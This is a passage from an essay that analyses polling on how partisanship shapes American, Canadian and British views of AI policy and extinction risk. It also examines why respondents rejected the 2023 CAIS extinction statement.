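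However, people can tell a pollster that human control is important without giving anything up. Someone can think it extremely important to prevent a nuclear meltdown while thinking one is very unlikely. Agreement on such a question shows that Democrats and Republicans want the same outcome, but they may still have different estimates of p(doom).

Mentioning a drawback doesn't always divide people. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten chose careful development, including majorities of every group. The word "careful" is attractive, while Politico's question asked people to accept that the country might fall behind. A voter who hasn't thought much about the trade-off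 can sincerely answer the two questions differently.

In a 2025 poll by Eichen and colleagues, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, so their conclusion that the parties are "of one mind" on regulation is a little generous. They also report that party had no significant effect once they controlled for other characteristics, but these included ideology. Since most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, controlling for ideology could have removed much of party's effect. Kahan's second nanotechnology study had the same problem.

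Partisanship therefore appears to affect people's views on AI policy more than their beliefs about the risk, but the evidence no longer supports saying that it affects only their policy views. Beliefs may be dividing along party lines because policy views already have. In Kahan's geoengineering experiment, people judged the evidence for global warming partly by whether they liked the remedy. Conservatives who dislike the idea of an AI pause might likewise come to find the danger less convincing. The YouGov series gives this little support so far, since conservatives' concern about extinction hasn't fallen.

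### Canada and Britain

American polls can't show whether a left-right divide would exist without American leaders, so evidence from other countries is useful. Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about AI's effects on prices, product quality and jobs, including whether AI would help workers do their jobs or replace them.

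The researchers used latent class analysis, which looks for groups of people who answer many questions in similar ways. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that they found four. At one extreme were people who expected AI to help workers and lower prices, and at the other were people who expected companies to use it to replace workers and harm consumers. These beliefs already followed party lines. Those who saw a threat preferred policies that would delay job losses, such as restrictions on automation, while the optimists preferred helping workers adapt, for example through retraining.

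This is evidence that party and beliefs about cause and effect are correlated, at least for the economy, but it doesn't show why. Dolan suggests that voters adopt the views of their chosen leaders, though a single survey can't establish that. A woman who thinks employers generally use new machines to cut wages may have joined a left-wing party for that reason, and may expect them to use AI the same way without any politician telling her so. The survey also had no question about extinction, and a person's view of retraining gives little indication of their p(doom).

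In Britain, Perez and Dutta (2025) found that people with right-wing views were more positive about the benefits of a range of AI applications, and that political orientation also shaped views on regulation. When the report was published, Labour, the main left-wing party, was in government and trying to increase the use of AI, so left-leaning people who were wary of AI were not just repeating their party's position. This is some evidence against leader-following as a general explanation, and it suggests that values such as distrust of large companies can produce a divide on their own.

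But those values alone don't explain the divide, because American Democrats weren't the more worried party until 2025. Values may matter only once people connect AI with companies, wages and the environment, and American liberals seem to have made that connection recently.

### Why people rejected the extinction statement in 2023

Some older evidence is consistent with this. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a survey that asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why. The researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed.

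The most common reason, which 36% gave, was that other problems were more important. Climate change came up particularly often. About 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Around 9% said people would stay in control of AI, and the same share mentioned its benefits. Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

So most of those who rejected the statement did not say that extinction was impossible. Many were objecting to the comparison with nuclear war. Disagreement with the statement is a poor measure of disbelief because people's answers depend on both how likely they think extinction is and how they rank priorities, as do answers to a question about pausing AI.

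Of those who disagreed, 43% of people younger than the median age said other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of older people. Rethink Priorities notes that many of these answers referred to climate change or other progressive causes. In 2023, worry about AI competed with causes that young liberals already cared about. It competes less now that data centres have made AI an environmental issue. This might help explain why liberals have become so much more worried, although nobody has followed the same people over time to test this.

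Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know why they hold an opinion and may think of reasons only when someone asks. A person may also have several objections, so answering the one they mention would not change their opinion. Nobody in the published examples says they disagree because of their party, but people would seldom say that even if it were true.

The people who said "not yet" could now show whether they meant it. One of them pointed out in 2023 that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. If the weakness of AI was what reassured him, its progress since then should have made him more worried. If he is just as calm and now gives a different reason, the original reason probably had little to do with his calm.
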